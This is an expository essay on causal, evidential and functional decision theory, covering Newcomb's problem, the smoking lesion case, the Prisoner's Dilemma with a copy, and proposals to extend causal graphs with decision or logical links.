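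An agent's own choice can be like the rain. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, gives a numerical example that fits the smoking case. An agent is certain that her choice is free but has two equally likely hypotheses about the chances. On the first, she has a 90% chance of freely choosing to smoke and a 90% chance of cancer. On the second, both chances are 10%. Smoking and cancer are independent on each hypothesis. But if she smokes, the first becomes 90% likely, so her estimated risk of cancer is

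0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If she abstains, the probability is 18%. Conditioning on a free choice therefore gives an expected utility of -810 for smoking and -180 for abstaining, and she abstains because of a correlation that a causal theorist would tell her to ignore.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids this by going back to Lewis's version of CDT. Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. Stern replaces these with causal models, each consisting of a graph and the chances that go with it. If K stands for such a model, the rule is

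EU(A) = Σ P(K) · V(do(A), K)

where V is the value of the act if K is true. Because P(K) is not conditional on the act, her risk of cancer is 50% whatever she does. Smoking is worth -490 and abstaining -500, so she smokes. This is the result a causal theorist wants, but it gives up Glymour and Meek's idea that both sides can use Jeffrey's formula.

Stern has since tried to save that idea by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. According to a principle called "chance transparency", an agent makes a genuine choice only if she is certain of her chance of choosing each option. Schwarz's agent violates this, since she doesn't know whether her chance of smoking is 90% or 10%. If both hypotheses gave the same chance of smoking, smoking would be no evidence for either.

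Chance transparency doesn't help when the agent already knows something about the outcome. In Stern's example, an oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a more dangerous genetic condition:

Smoking → Low birth weight ← Genetic condition

If she smokes, her smoking may explain the low weight, which makes the genetic condition less likely. Smoking is therefore good news for her, even if her choice is entirely free and she knows all the probabilities. But smoking can't change the baby's genes, so a causal theorist would tell her not to take up a habit she finds unpleasant.

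Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, proposes instead that the agent update on such evidence by supposing that something from outside the graph made the baby underweight. This supposition removes the link between smoking and the genetic condition. To justify it, Stern later suggested "chance indifference", the principle that all the options in a genuine choice have the same chance. This principle seems too strict, as Stern acknowledges, because upbringing and personality often dispose people to choose one way.

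### When the agent doubts that she is free

The half-certain smoker averaged two results, one for each possibility. Stern (2019) argues in *Decision and Intervention* that this method fails when a choice could be unfree in more than one way.

Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume and is deciding whether to use dye. She knows that iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, and that an obsession with Halloween causes both yellowish skin and unpopularity at school. Her decision might come from the obsession, but she is certain that it doesn't come from an iron deficiency. The simple average doesn't reflect this difference. For the possibility that she isn't free, it uses the probability of fatigue given yellowish skin, so fatigue counts as a reason against the dye.

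Stern's solution is to evaluate Moriah's intention to dye her skin instead of the color itself. Her intention may be evidence that she is obsessed with Halloween, so unpopularity can count against using the dye. Fatigue can't count against it, because her intention isn't evidence of iron deficiency. Moriah then averages over the causal models she thinks possible, as in the earlier theory.

This version agrees with many people's judgment about a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she cares more about staying alive, and she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose she values living in a world without psychopaths at 10, dying at -100 and leaving the button alone at 0. If she starts out 1% confident that she is a psychopath, a free choice to press is worth 0.99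 × 10 - 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and an unfree choice to press is worth -100. Under Stern's theory, she should press only if she is more than about 92% confident that her choice is free.

The same theory advises people to abstain in the smoking lesion case if they think the lesion might well influence their intention. Most philosophers disagree, including many who wouldn't press the button. Stern suggests that people assume by default that their choices are free. The button makes them ask whether they are psychopaths, which reminds them that their choice might be evidence about it. The lesion case doesn't remind them of this, because a free choice to smoke is better by the same amount whether or not one has the lesion. This may explain why people judge the two cases differently, but someone who thinks smoking is clearly right will still count the advice to abstain against Stern's theory.

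### Can a predictable agent think her choice is free?

An agent facing Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor is usually right about people like her. If her choice were free in Glymour and Meek's sense, it would be independent of the prediction, so she would have to think of herself as an exception. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that she has no reason to think this.

The predictor's mistakes don't make the agent's choice an intervention either. Schwarz imagines that certain causes completely determine what she will do, and that the predictor sometimes errs because it has incomplete information about them. Her choice is then no freer when the predictor is wrong than when it is right. Some causes may also count as interventions in the graph but have nothing to do with her agency. For example, random electrical activity in her muscles, which she can't control, could make her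 grab one box.

One reply is that the rules of rational choice apply only to free choices. In Stern's version, the agent can be confident that she isn't choosing freely but should set that possibility aside and decide as if she were. However, she might then be almost certain that the advice was for a situation she wasn't in. Schwarz also objects that many people study decision theory to program artificial agents, which have to choose even though almost nobody thinks their choices are uncaused.

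The philosopher Michael Dummett made a related point about someone wavering between one box and two. She may despair at the thought that the predictor already knows what she will do, but that thought doesn't help her decide or excuse her from deciding. She has a choice to make as long as she will do whatever she decides to do and doesn't yet know what that is.

### Evaluating an act without explaining it

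A causal theorist can avoid this difficulty by dropping the claim that the agent believes she is intervening. The theorist can then use do(A) to work out what an act would achieve without assuming anything about why she does it. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a thermostat will turn the heating on tonight can still calculate how cold the house would get if the heating stayed off.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates the two questions within a single model. For the smoking lesion, the model has one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its causes. The equation for smoking describes how a person comes to smoke, and can include the lesion, her beliefs and the decision theory she follows. To find out how smoking would affect her, we delete that equation and set smoking to "yes" in the others, leaving her lesion unchanged.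 She can therefore accept that the lesion makes her more likely to smoke, or even determines that she will, and still calculate that smoking would do her no harm. Dawid does something similar with regime indicators, comparing the results of different treatments without assigning probabilities to the doctor's act.

This also solves the 82% risk problem. As Schwarz notes, *conditioning* on an intervention differs from *supposing* that one does the act. An agent who conditions on freely smoking learns something about which hypothesis is true, but if she only supposes that she smokes, she keeps the same confidence in each hypothesis and her risk stays at 50%.

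The drawback is that the dispute is once again about how to choose. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can now agree on every fact about what causes their decisions, so Glymour and Meek's question about freedom no longer separates them. They still disagree because the two-boxer compares what the acts would bring about, while the one-boxer compares what they indicate. The notation will not settle the dispute either. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

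Schwarz at first thought that causal theorists didn't need interventions. In Newcomb's problem, they could use two causal models, one in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each model, even if the agent conditions on the ordinary act. In a later post, *IDT again*, he reports that a conversation with Stern convinced him that doing without interventions wasn't so easy.

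### Price and the standpoint of someone deciding

Glymour and Meek explain a disagreement about evidence by appealing to causes. The philosopher Huw Price instead explains what causal beliefs are by appealing to evidence. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) models his view on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that part of what "chance" means is that beliefs about chance should guide our confidence. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should normally be 50% confident of heads. But he allowed an exception for people with direct information about the result, such as a glimpse of it in a crystal ball.

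Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's support for CDT. Suppose an agent will win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and she can also take a free dollar. A seer who is right 99% of the time tells her that the coin will land heads if she leaves the dollar and tails if she takes it. Taking the dollar has no effect on the coin.

- If she goes by the chances, leaving the dollar is worth $50 and taking it is worth $51.
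- If she goes by the seer, leaving the dollar is worth $99 and taking it is worth $2.

Lewis's exception lets her trust the seer, which favors leaving the dollar. His causal theory tells her to take it.

Price borrows a solution from the philosopher Ned Hall, who suggested that we count all evidence as relevant to chance. If a crystal ball reveals how a coin will land, the chances are stranger than we thought. Price proposes treating causation the same way. If an agent has good reason to think, while she is deciding, that taking one box makes the million more likely, taking one box is for her a way of getting the million, and she should regard it as a cause. CDT and EDT become, in his phrase, "objective and subjective faces of the same practical coin".

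Price therefore recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem. He thinks causal theorists should accept this because causation is strange in such cases. In more realistic cases, he sides with causal theorists and argues that evidential agents should follow their advice. For example, if the tickle defense works in the smoking lesion case, smoking is neither further evidence of cancer nor, from the agent's standpoint, a way of getting it.

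Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1994) presents a partly similar formal theory from computer science. It defines cause and effect in terms of decisions, so what counts as a cause can vary with the decisions available.

Price expects critics to object that his proposal is a verbal trick, because renaming a correlation can't make an irrational act rational. A causal realist, who thinks causal relations don't depend on anyone's point of view, can make this objection more specific. If the agent takes one box and finds the million, she could still have had another $1,000 by taking both, even if she calls her choice a cause of the million. Price's proposal also seems to make causation depend on point of view. Someone who saw the predictor fill the box would not regard the agent's choice as affecting its contents, even though the agent would.

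Dummett's discussion suggests an answer to the first point. After taking one box, the agent may be entitled to say that she would have got $1,001,000 by taking both, but that is a remark about how we use such conditionals. Before she chose, it was very likely that she would get only $1,000 if she took both, and Dummett thought she would be a fool to ignore this. The second point is harder to answer because Price accepts some subjectivity about causation, which the realist rejects.

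Realists also deny that crystal-ball cases force them to concede this. *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of CDT and claims that this version faces no new threat when agents know about the future consequences of their choices.

### Ahmed's case for doing without causal beliefs

Price keeps causal beliefs but ties them to evidence. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argued in a 2014 book that rational choice doesn't need causal beliefs.

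In realistic versions of the smoking lesion, Ahmed accepts the tickle defense, so the agent should smoke under EDT as well as CDT. The theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, but there an agent who follows EDT expects to end up richer. He concludes that we should prefer EDT because it is simpler, unless someone can find a case in which causal information leads to a better choice.

In one of his examples, a medieval soldier on the eve of a battle can spend his last thirty florins on a suit of armor or on getting drunk. A predictor tells him that he will be dead by the end of the next day, and such predictions are right 99% of the time, whether or not the person wears armor. Under EDT, armor leaves his chance of survival at 1%, so he should get drunk. Ahmed thinks that CDT, as usually stated, arguably has no answer here. A causal theorist may still feel that armor is worth buying because it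 stops swords. Price could presumably reply that, given what this soldier knows, armor is no longer a way to survive.

Causal theorists can object that Ahmed's comparison assumes the agent already has the right conditional probabilities. The soldier learns from a predictor that armor makes no difference, but a soldier with only a list of past casualties would face the same confounding as Shpitser's doctors. Ahmed can reply that facts about how the men on the list came to wear armor are evidence too, and that the soldier needs them whichever theory he follows.

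## What can causal decision theory not express about predictors and copies?

Shpitser's objection to CDT is about linked decisions. In Pearl's notation, an agent can write do(A) for setting her own act, or do(A, B) for setting her act and someone else's separately, but she can't write that setting A also sets B unless A causes B. Shpitser thought CDT was fairly reasonable in a world without linked decisions. But he argued that an agent who faces a predictor or a copy of herself has the same problem as an evidential agent with hospital records, because neither can state a fact she needs within her theory.

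### How an intervention cuts the link

Recall the causal graph of Newcomb's problem:

Choice ← Predisposition → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

The operation do(Choice) deletes the arrow into the choice:

Choice    Predisposition → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

The deleted arrow was the only connection between the choice and the contents of the box. Suppose half of all people are predisposed to take one box and half to take both, everyone acts on their predisposition, and the predictor is right 90% of the time.

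| | Chance of the million, given the choice | Chance of the million, after do(choice) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 90% | 50% |
| Both boxes | 10% | 50% |

Under EDT, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000. Under CDT, they are worth $500,000 and $501,000.

A causal agent can express the correlation, since the first graph represents it. When a LessWrong reader asked for a way to draw correlations in causal graphs, Shpitser pointed out that researchers already use a two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause. This doesn't help a causal agent, because do(Choice) also deletes two-headed arrows that point to the choice. She can't express a correlation between two acts that persists when someone sets one of them, although neither act causes the other.

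If the causal graph had an arrow from the choice to the prediction, intervening on the choice would leave that arrow in place, and CDT would recommend taking one box. Some contributors to LessWrong think the arrow belongs in the graph if the predictor never errs. But it would mean that the choice causes an earlier prediction, and in the usual story it doesn't. If two copies decide at the same moment, it isn't clear which way the arrow between their choices should point. Arrows in both directions would form a loop, which standard causal graphs don't allow.

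### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Suppose the agent's opponent is a copy of her, and she cares only about her own payoff:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Under CDT, she holds fixed the probability p that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 4p + (1 - p) = 3p + 1. She gains 1 by defecting whatever p is, so she defects however similar the copy is.

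The two choices match with probability m, assumed to be the same whichever act she chooses. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 4(1 - m) = 4 - 3m, so she should cooperate when m is above two thirds.

| Chance of matching | Cooperating under EDT | Defecting under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 66.7% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a similar example with two identical, deterministic programs. They object that a causal agent compares acts by varying its own choice while holding the copy's fixed, although one program cannot cooperate while the other defects. In their view, CDT ignores "non-causal logical constraints". They would also cooperate with an opponent who matched them only 90% of the time.

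Soares and Fallenstein accept that CDT correctly answers a slightly different question. If a programmer can change one copy's code after the copying, she should make it defect, since the change won't affect what the other copy does. But if she is writing the code that both copies will run, she should make it cooperate. Intervening on one copy's act resembles the first case, but Soares and Fallenstein think an agent making up its mind is closer to the second.

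### Lewis on replicas

The prisoners' dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, shows this by changing the prizes. Each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the *other* leaves the $1,000 behind. For each prisoner, the other's choice plays the role of the prediction.

Lewis argues that causal decision theory leaves out nothing essential about predictors and copies. The prediction in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a forecast either, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, but the easiest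 one to find is another person facing the same choice.

A poor replica will do. If r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, EDT and CDT disagree once the average chance of a match exceeds

(1 + r) / 2

With Lewis's prizes, the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. The formula also gives the threshold of two thirds in the table above, where an agent gets 1 for defecting and 3 if her copy cooperates, so r is 1/3. Some philosophers have questioned whether the two problems are always the same, because the agents may know different things. Lewis accepts that if two prisoners are too unlike each other, both theories recommend defecting.

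### Two calculators

Whether a causal graph leaves something out is partly a question about belief, which we can ask without mentioning decisions. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are about to compute 123 × 456. You know their exact physical state but haven't worked out the answer. If you then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even if light hasn't had time to travel between them.

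An ordinary causal graph implies that seeing one calculator's display shouldn't change what you expect the other to show. The two calculators may have a common cause, such as the factory that made them, but you already know everything about their state that the factory could have influenced, and that knowledge should screen off one display from the other. Sealed envelopes do behave this way. If someone sends copies of the same letter to Mars and Venus, you learn what is in one by opening the other, unless you have already read the letter.

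Suppose a reliable friend tells you that the answer is either 56,088 or 56,808, and you think these are equally likely. If the displays were independent, they would have a 50% chance of differing, so you should be willing to pay up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if they differ. But unless one of the calculators is faulty, you would certainly lose your money.

Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another variable, for the result of the calculation itself:

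Display on Mars ← Result of 123 × 456 → Display on Venus

We reason about this variable much as we do about an ordinary common cause. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, we would infer that the answer was probably 56,088 and that the third had malfunctioned. This kind of correlation is a logical dependence, which holds because two events compute the same function, not because one causes the other.

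Someone who could see all the consequences of what she knows would not need the extra variable. She would be certain that each display would show 56,088, and would learn nothing about one from the other. The physical graph therefore misstates only the beliefs of people who haven't done the calculation. But an agent who is still deciding is always in this position about her own choice. She may know everything that goes into her reasoning, but not yet what she will conclude.

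The calculator example doesn't show that CDT gives bad advice. A causal theorist can add the result of the agent's reasoning to the graph as another common cause of her act and her copy's act. The operation do(A) then cuts her act off from that result too, and she still defects. To conclude that she should cooperate, one has to treat choosing as setting the shared result, as functional decision theory does.

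### The case for taking both boxes

Causal theorists reply that CDT describes Newcomb's problem correctly and that taking both boxes is the right answer. They appeal to *dominance*, the principle that if one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, the agent should choose it. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

Dominance needs a restriction. The student with an exam would rather have fun whether she is going to pass or fail, but she should still study, because studying makes her more likely to pass. Causal theorists allow an agent to rely on dominance when her act has no effect on which state is actual. Evidential theorists also require that the act be no evidence about the state. The contents of the opaque box meet the causal condition but not the evidential one.

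Causal theorists defend the weaker condition by distinguishing dependence from control. Someone who reads the calculator display on Mars learns what the one on Venus shows, but she doesn't make it show that. If she rewires the Mars calculator to display 7, the Venus calculator will still show 56,088. Similarly, the agent learns something about the box from her choice, but her choice can't change what is in it.

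A causal theorist, then, thinks do(A) should remove the link between the choice and the prediction. The same operation stopped a doctor from treating her own prescription as a sign that her patient was very ill. If the notation made the prediction change with the choice, the theorist would say, it would wrongly imply that the agent can influence the prediction.

Lewis applied this reasoning even to copies. He thought it rational for two prisoners to defect no matter how alike they are, or how certain they are that they will choose alike, because each "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". Schwarz also thinks it is rational to take both boxes.

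Yudkowsky also objects that deleting the arrow produces false predictions. In the example above, someone about to take both boxes would put the chance of the million at 50%, when she should put it at 10%. This is a good objection to using do(A) as a forecast, but CDT doesn't tell her to do that. She can forecast with the 10% figure and compare her options with the 50% figure. One-boxers find it strange to choose using a probability one doesn't believe. A causal theorist can answer that she needs only the $1,000 difference between the options, which is the same whatever probability she holds fixed.

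Shpitser's second charge is harder to assess than his first. Everyone agreed which treatments would save more patients, so an agent who chose the wrong ones had clearly made a mistake. There is no such agreement about what to do in cases with predictors and copies. CDT is missing something only if the right advice is to take one box, because it has no means to explain why that would be right.

### What does the agent control?

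Both sides agree that the agent sends no signal to her copy, but they disagree about whether she needs to. John Leslie (1991) imagines a universe in which each person has an exact double in the other half. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at one here, because his double will do the same. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. He thinks Lewis saw the force of such examples but refused to accept what followed from them.

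A causal theorist can agree that two birds will die if Leslie throws the stone. But she denies that the second death is a reason for him to throw it, because the double would have thrown his own stone even if Leslie had not. Leslie answers that someone who would have acted differently from him isn't his double.

The two sides therefore disagree about what to hold fixed when the agent imagines acting differently. One-boxers say that a mismatch between exact copies is impossible, so she should ignore it. That argument is incomplete, because if she is a deterministic program that is going to defect, it is also impossible, given her code and inputs, for her to cooperate. As Soares and Fallenstein note, any decision theory has to specify what would happen if a deterministic agent did something it won't do. A causal theorist imagines changing the agent's act and leaving everything it doesn't cause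 alone, including the copy's act. Someone who cooperates imagines changing the result of the reasoning that both copies carry out, which changes both acts.

One-boxers sometimes appeal to practice rounds, in which you play Newcomb's problem many times with toy money. You try changing your mind at the last moment, or choosing by whether a sentence you just made up has an odd number of letters, but the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, it would feel as if you could decide what was in the opaque box. Ordinarily, a correlation that persists however we vary one side is good evidence of causation. A causal theorist has to say that here it is evidence only of a very good predictor, and that you could have had an extra $1,000 of toy money in every round in which you took one box. The argument needs an extraordinarily accurate predictor and is much weaker when the prediction is right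 60% of the time, although EDT still recommends taking one box.

### Why the lesion is not a copy

The lesion and the copy are both correlated with the agent's choice, but they are related to her reasoning in different ways. Let z stand for everything that goes into her decision, including her beliefs, her preferences and what she has observed, and let f stand for the way she reasons from these to an act. Her choice is then f(z). The two cases are

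Lesion → z → f(z) = her choice

f(z) = her choice, and f(z) = her copy's choice

The lesion affects z, the inputs to her reasoning, for example by giving her a craving. If she knows z, her choice tells her nothing more about whether she has the lesion. The copy applies the same reasoning, f, to the same inputs. Even if she knows all of z, she doesn't yet know f(z), and when she finds out, she also learns what the copy does. Similarly, if you know that someone pressed the same keys on two calculators but you haven't worked out the answer, seeing one display still tells you what the other shows.

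*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* uses the tickle defense by treating a smoker's liking for cigarettes as something she already knows when she starts reasoning. The theory as stated doesn't cover agents that can't observe their own preferences, like the robots in Demski's example.

The two cases also differ when her reasoning changes. Being persuaded by an argument for abstaining makes her no less likely to have the lesion. But if she is persuaded by an argument for cooperating, an exact copy who has read the same argument is persuaded too.

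Neither EDT nor CDT has a formula that distinguishes a correlation due to a copy from one due to a lesion. Under CDT, the agent ignores both. Under EDT, she counts whatever correlation remains given what she knows, whether it comes from a copy or from a lesion whose influence she can't detect.

The usual version of Newcomb's problem specifies only that the predictor is reliable, which leaves open which kind of correlation is involved. A predictor who simulates the agent's reasoning is like a copy. One who looks for a gene that gives people a taste for taking both boxes is more like a doctor who finds the lesion. An agent who already knows about her taste then learns nothing about the box from her choice, and she should take both boxes under either theory. So someone who wants to smoke in the lesion case but take one box in Newcomb's problem, on the grounds that only the second involves a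 copy of her reasoning, has to know how the predictor works.

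## Can the causal graph be extended to include logical links?

Several authors have tried to keep CDT's method of setting a variable and seeing what changes, but to redraw the graph so that an intervention still cuts the agent off from the lesion while leaving her connected to her predictor or copy. Their proposals differ over which variable she sets when she chooses and whether the added link is causal.

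### Spohn's decision node

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn favored taking both boxes for about thirty years before he changed his mind. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal theorist should take one box, because the usual graph leaves out the agent's decision. The decision is the state of mind that ends in an intention, and the choice is the act it causes. The decision may also be what the predictor detects:

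Choice ← Decision → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

All of these arrows are causal in the ordinary sense. The agent now sets the decision, which changes both the choice and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, deciding on one box is worth an expected $990,000 and deciding on both is worth an expected $11,000.

Eells had also given the decision its own place in the graph, but he assumed that some earlier factor influenced both the decision and the prediction. An agent who sets her decision then breaks the link to that factor, so she takes both boxes. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion is such a factor:

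Smoking ← Decision ← Lesion → Cancer

Setting the decision deletes the arrow from the lesion. The agent's risk of cancer is then the same whatever she decides, so she smokes. Spohn contrasts this with an odder case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Someone who knew this should abstain, and ideally should not even want to smoke.

Causal theorists usually work with graphs that omit the decision, so Spohn also has to say what such a graph should look like. Omitting a common cause, here the decision, leaves its two effects correlated, and the normal convention is to draw an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. That arrow would run from the prediction to the choice, so intervening on the choice would delete it, and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the choice to the prediction, so that it survives the intervention.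 The arrow is only shorthand for the missing decision, so he doesn't mean that the choice affects the past. In his view, it makes no difference to the causal structure whether the decision's side effects come before or after the act.

The timing of the decision matters because the decision can cause the prediction only if it comes first. Spohn develops this point with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, you seem unable to form the intention. Spohn answers that you should decide tonight, in a strong sense that includes refusing to reconsider, and then drink. Critics reply that deciding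 tonight can't bind you tomorrow, because at noon you will have to choose again and can go against your earlier decision.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent may not hear about the boxes until she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she might discover, by deliberating, that she was committed to taking one box all along. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and perhaps they have unexamined commitments too. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. A two-boxer can reply that such an agent has learned good news about her past, but that taking one box now doesn't give her the commitment the predictor saw.

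Spohn's graph also doesn't cover copies. An agent's decision causes her own act, but her copy acts on its own decision. No causal arrow runs from her decision to the copy's act unless she decided to cooperate before she was copied.

### Links that are not causal

One could instead leave the causal arrows alone and add a second kind of link. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, replies to Spohn in this way. The proposal adds the agent's non-causal knowledge to a causal graph, in the form of what Poellinger calls "epistemic contours", and concludes that she should take one box. With a double line for the non-causal link, the graph could look like this:

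Choice ═ Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

The agent still intervenes on her choice. In Newcomb's problem, if the intervention deletes only causal arrows into the choice, the double line marking the logical link remains, and setting the choice to one box also settles the prediction. In the lesion case, only causal arrows connect smoking with cancer, so the intervention cuts that connection as usual and she smokes.

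In 2014 a contributor to LessWrong proposed a similar theory, CDT with entanglement, and tried to define the extra link exactly. In one version, agents a₁ and a₂ are entangled with respect to decisions d₁ and d₂ if, for every set of beliefs b,

a₁(b, d₁) = a₂(b, d₁) and a₁(b, d₂) = a₂(b, d₂)

Two agents' choices are entangled if the agents would act alike in both decisions whatever they believed. When an agent sets her own choice, she also sets every choice entangled with it to match. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a simulation of her, the simulation's choice is entangled with hers, so she takes one box. A lesion has no beliefs and makes no decisions, so it isn't entangled with anyone.

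This definition is so strict that it excludes a predictor who errs 1% of the time, because the predictor's model of the agent sometimes differs from her. A commenter suggested a looser theory, in which the links stand for any correlation the agent could learn from data and her choice affects whatever lies at the other end. But she could also learn the correlation between smoking and cancer from data, so the looser theory would bring confounding back unless something excluded that correlation. Another commenter asked where the entangled nodes came from, since the agent received a graph in which someone had already marked them.

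### Setting the output of an algorithm

Yudkowsky's two calculators suggested a different addition to the graph, a variable for the result of a shared calculation. His timeless decision theory (2010) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), add such a variable for the agent's own reasoning and treat choosing as setting it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a decision as the output of a fixed function f. Its input x includes the agent's beliefs, preferences and observations. The rule is

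EU(A) = Σ P(O | do(f(x) = A)) · U(O)

It differs from CDT's formula only in the variable that the agent sets. In Newcomb's problem, the graph is

Choice ← f(x) → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

Setting f(x) to "one box" changes both the choice and the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the totals are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. In the smoking lesion case, the graph is

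f(x) → Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

f(x) can affect the lesion or cancer only through smoking, which is harmless. So under FDT she smokes, as she would under CDT. FDT thus uses one rule to reach both parts of the mixed verdict that many people favor.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the two graphs differently because a good prediction depends on what the agent's reasoning concludes, while whether she has cancer does not. They call this relationship "subjunctive dependence" and distinguish it from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither one's color depends on the other's, because buying a green one in Paris would not change the one in Tokyo.

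They support the distinction with an argument about advance commitments. A causal agent will sign a contract that binds her to take one box if it is offered before the predictor looks at her, because signing makes the million more likely. She will refuse a contract not to smoke, because it won't change her chance of cancer. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to a decision. A causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes if she never had the chance to sign.

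FDT handles confounding in hospital records the same way CDT does. In the drug study, the new doctor's reasoning determines her prescription but not her patient's vital signs, so setting f(x) to "treat" gives the same risk of death as back-door adjustment. She still needs the causal graph to know to adjust for vital signs.

The lesion case becomes harder if the lesion gives people a taste for smoking that they can't detect. Yudkowsky and Soares then include two functions, one for an agent with the taste and one for an agent without it, and the lesion determines which function controls the agent's act. An agent with the lesion can set only the output of her own function, and she doesn't know which one that is. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she has the lesion, she expects to gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 by smoking, so she still smokes. But Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon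 the case, for much the same reason that Demski thought it badly posed. They prefer XOR blackmail, in which an evidential agent can't use the tickle defense.

A common objection is that an agent who follows FDT will be almost certain that the opaque box is full, so she might as well take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she asks what would happen if f(x) were "both boxes", not if her hand moved differently while her reasoning stayed the same. If f(x) were "both boxes", the opaque box would probably be empty. They give the same answer to the dominance argument, which assumes that the prediction stays fixed while the choice varies. Their reply shows that dominance isn't an independent argument for CDT, but not that f(x) is the right thing to vary.

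### A node for every rule

MacDermott and colleagues give the most systematic version of these graphs. In a mechanised causal graph, every variable has a companion that represents the rule for setting it. The companion of the agent's choice is her decision rule, which specifies what she would do in each situation she might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the graph contains this chain:

Choice ← Her rule → Predictor's rule → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

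The predictor's rule depends on hers because the predictor knows how she makes decisions. In this framework, an agent who follows FDT intervenes on her rule instead of her choice. The prediction changes with it, and she takes one box. The smoking lesion fits the same scheme if we suppose that the lesion influences her rule:

Smoking ← Her rule ← Lesion → Cancer

Intervening on the rule removes the arrow from the lesion, so she smokes.

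This intervention doesn't require any logical links. Her rule could be a physical feature of her brain that the predictor examined, and its effect on the prediction would then be ordinary causation, as in Spohn's graph. The copy is different. Suppose a single piece of source code produces the rules of two identical programs. There are two ways to draw the graph:

Her choice ← Her rule ← Source code → Copy's rule → Copy's choice

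Her choice ← Her rule → Copy's rule → Copy's choice

In the top graph, which is physical, changing her rule means changing the program on one machine. This has no effect on the other machine, so she defects. In the bottom graph, which MacDermott and colleagues call logical-causal, changing her rule means supposing that the same code gives a different result wherever it runs. The copy's rule then changes too, so she cooperates.

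They also separate FDT's use of logical links from its "updatelessness", meaning that an agent evaluates her rule without first conditioning on what she has observed. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects her to take one box *upon seeing the million*. If she sees it, she must decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind.

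| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but defects against a copy. Of the causal and functional theories in the table, only the two that use a logical-causal graph cooperate with a copy.

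### Ignoring what one can see

FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the million is in plain view. To see why, suppose again that the predictor is 99% accurate, and suppose also that the agent would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. What she sees determines which output she sets, f(million visible) or f(box empty), but seeing the million doesn't make her treat it as certain.

- If f(million visible) is "one box", she gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $990,010.
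- If f(million visible) is "both boxes", she gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $11,000.

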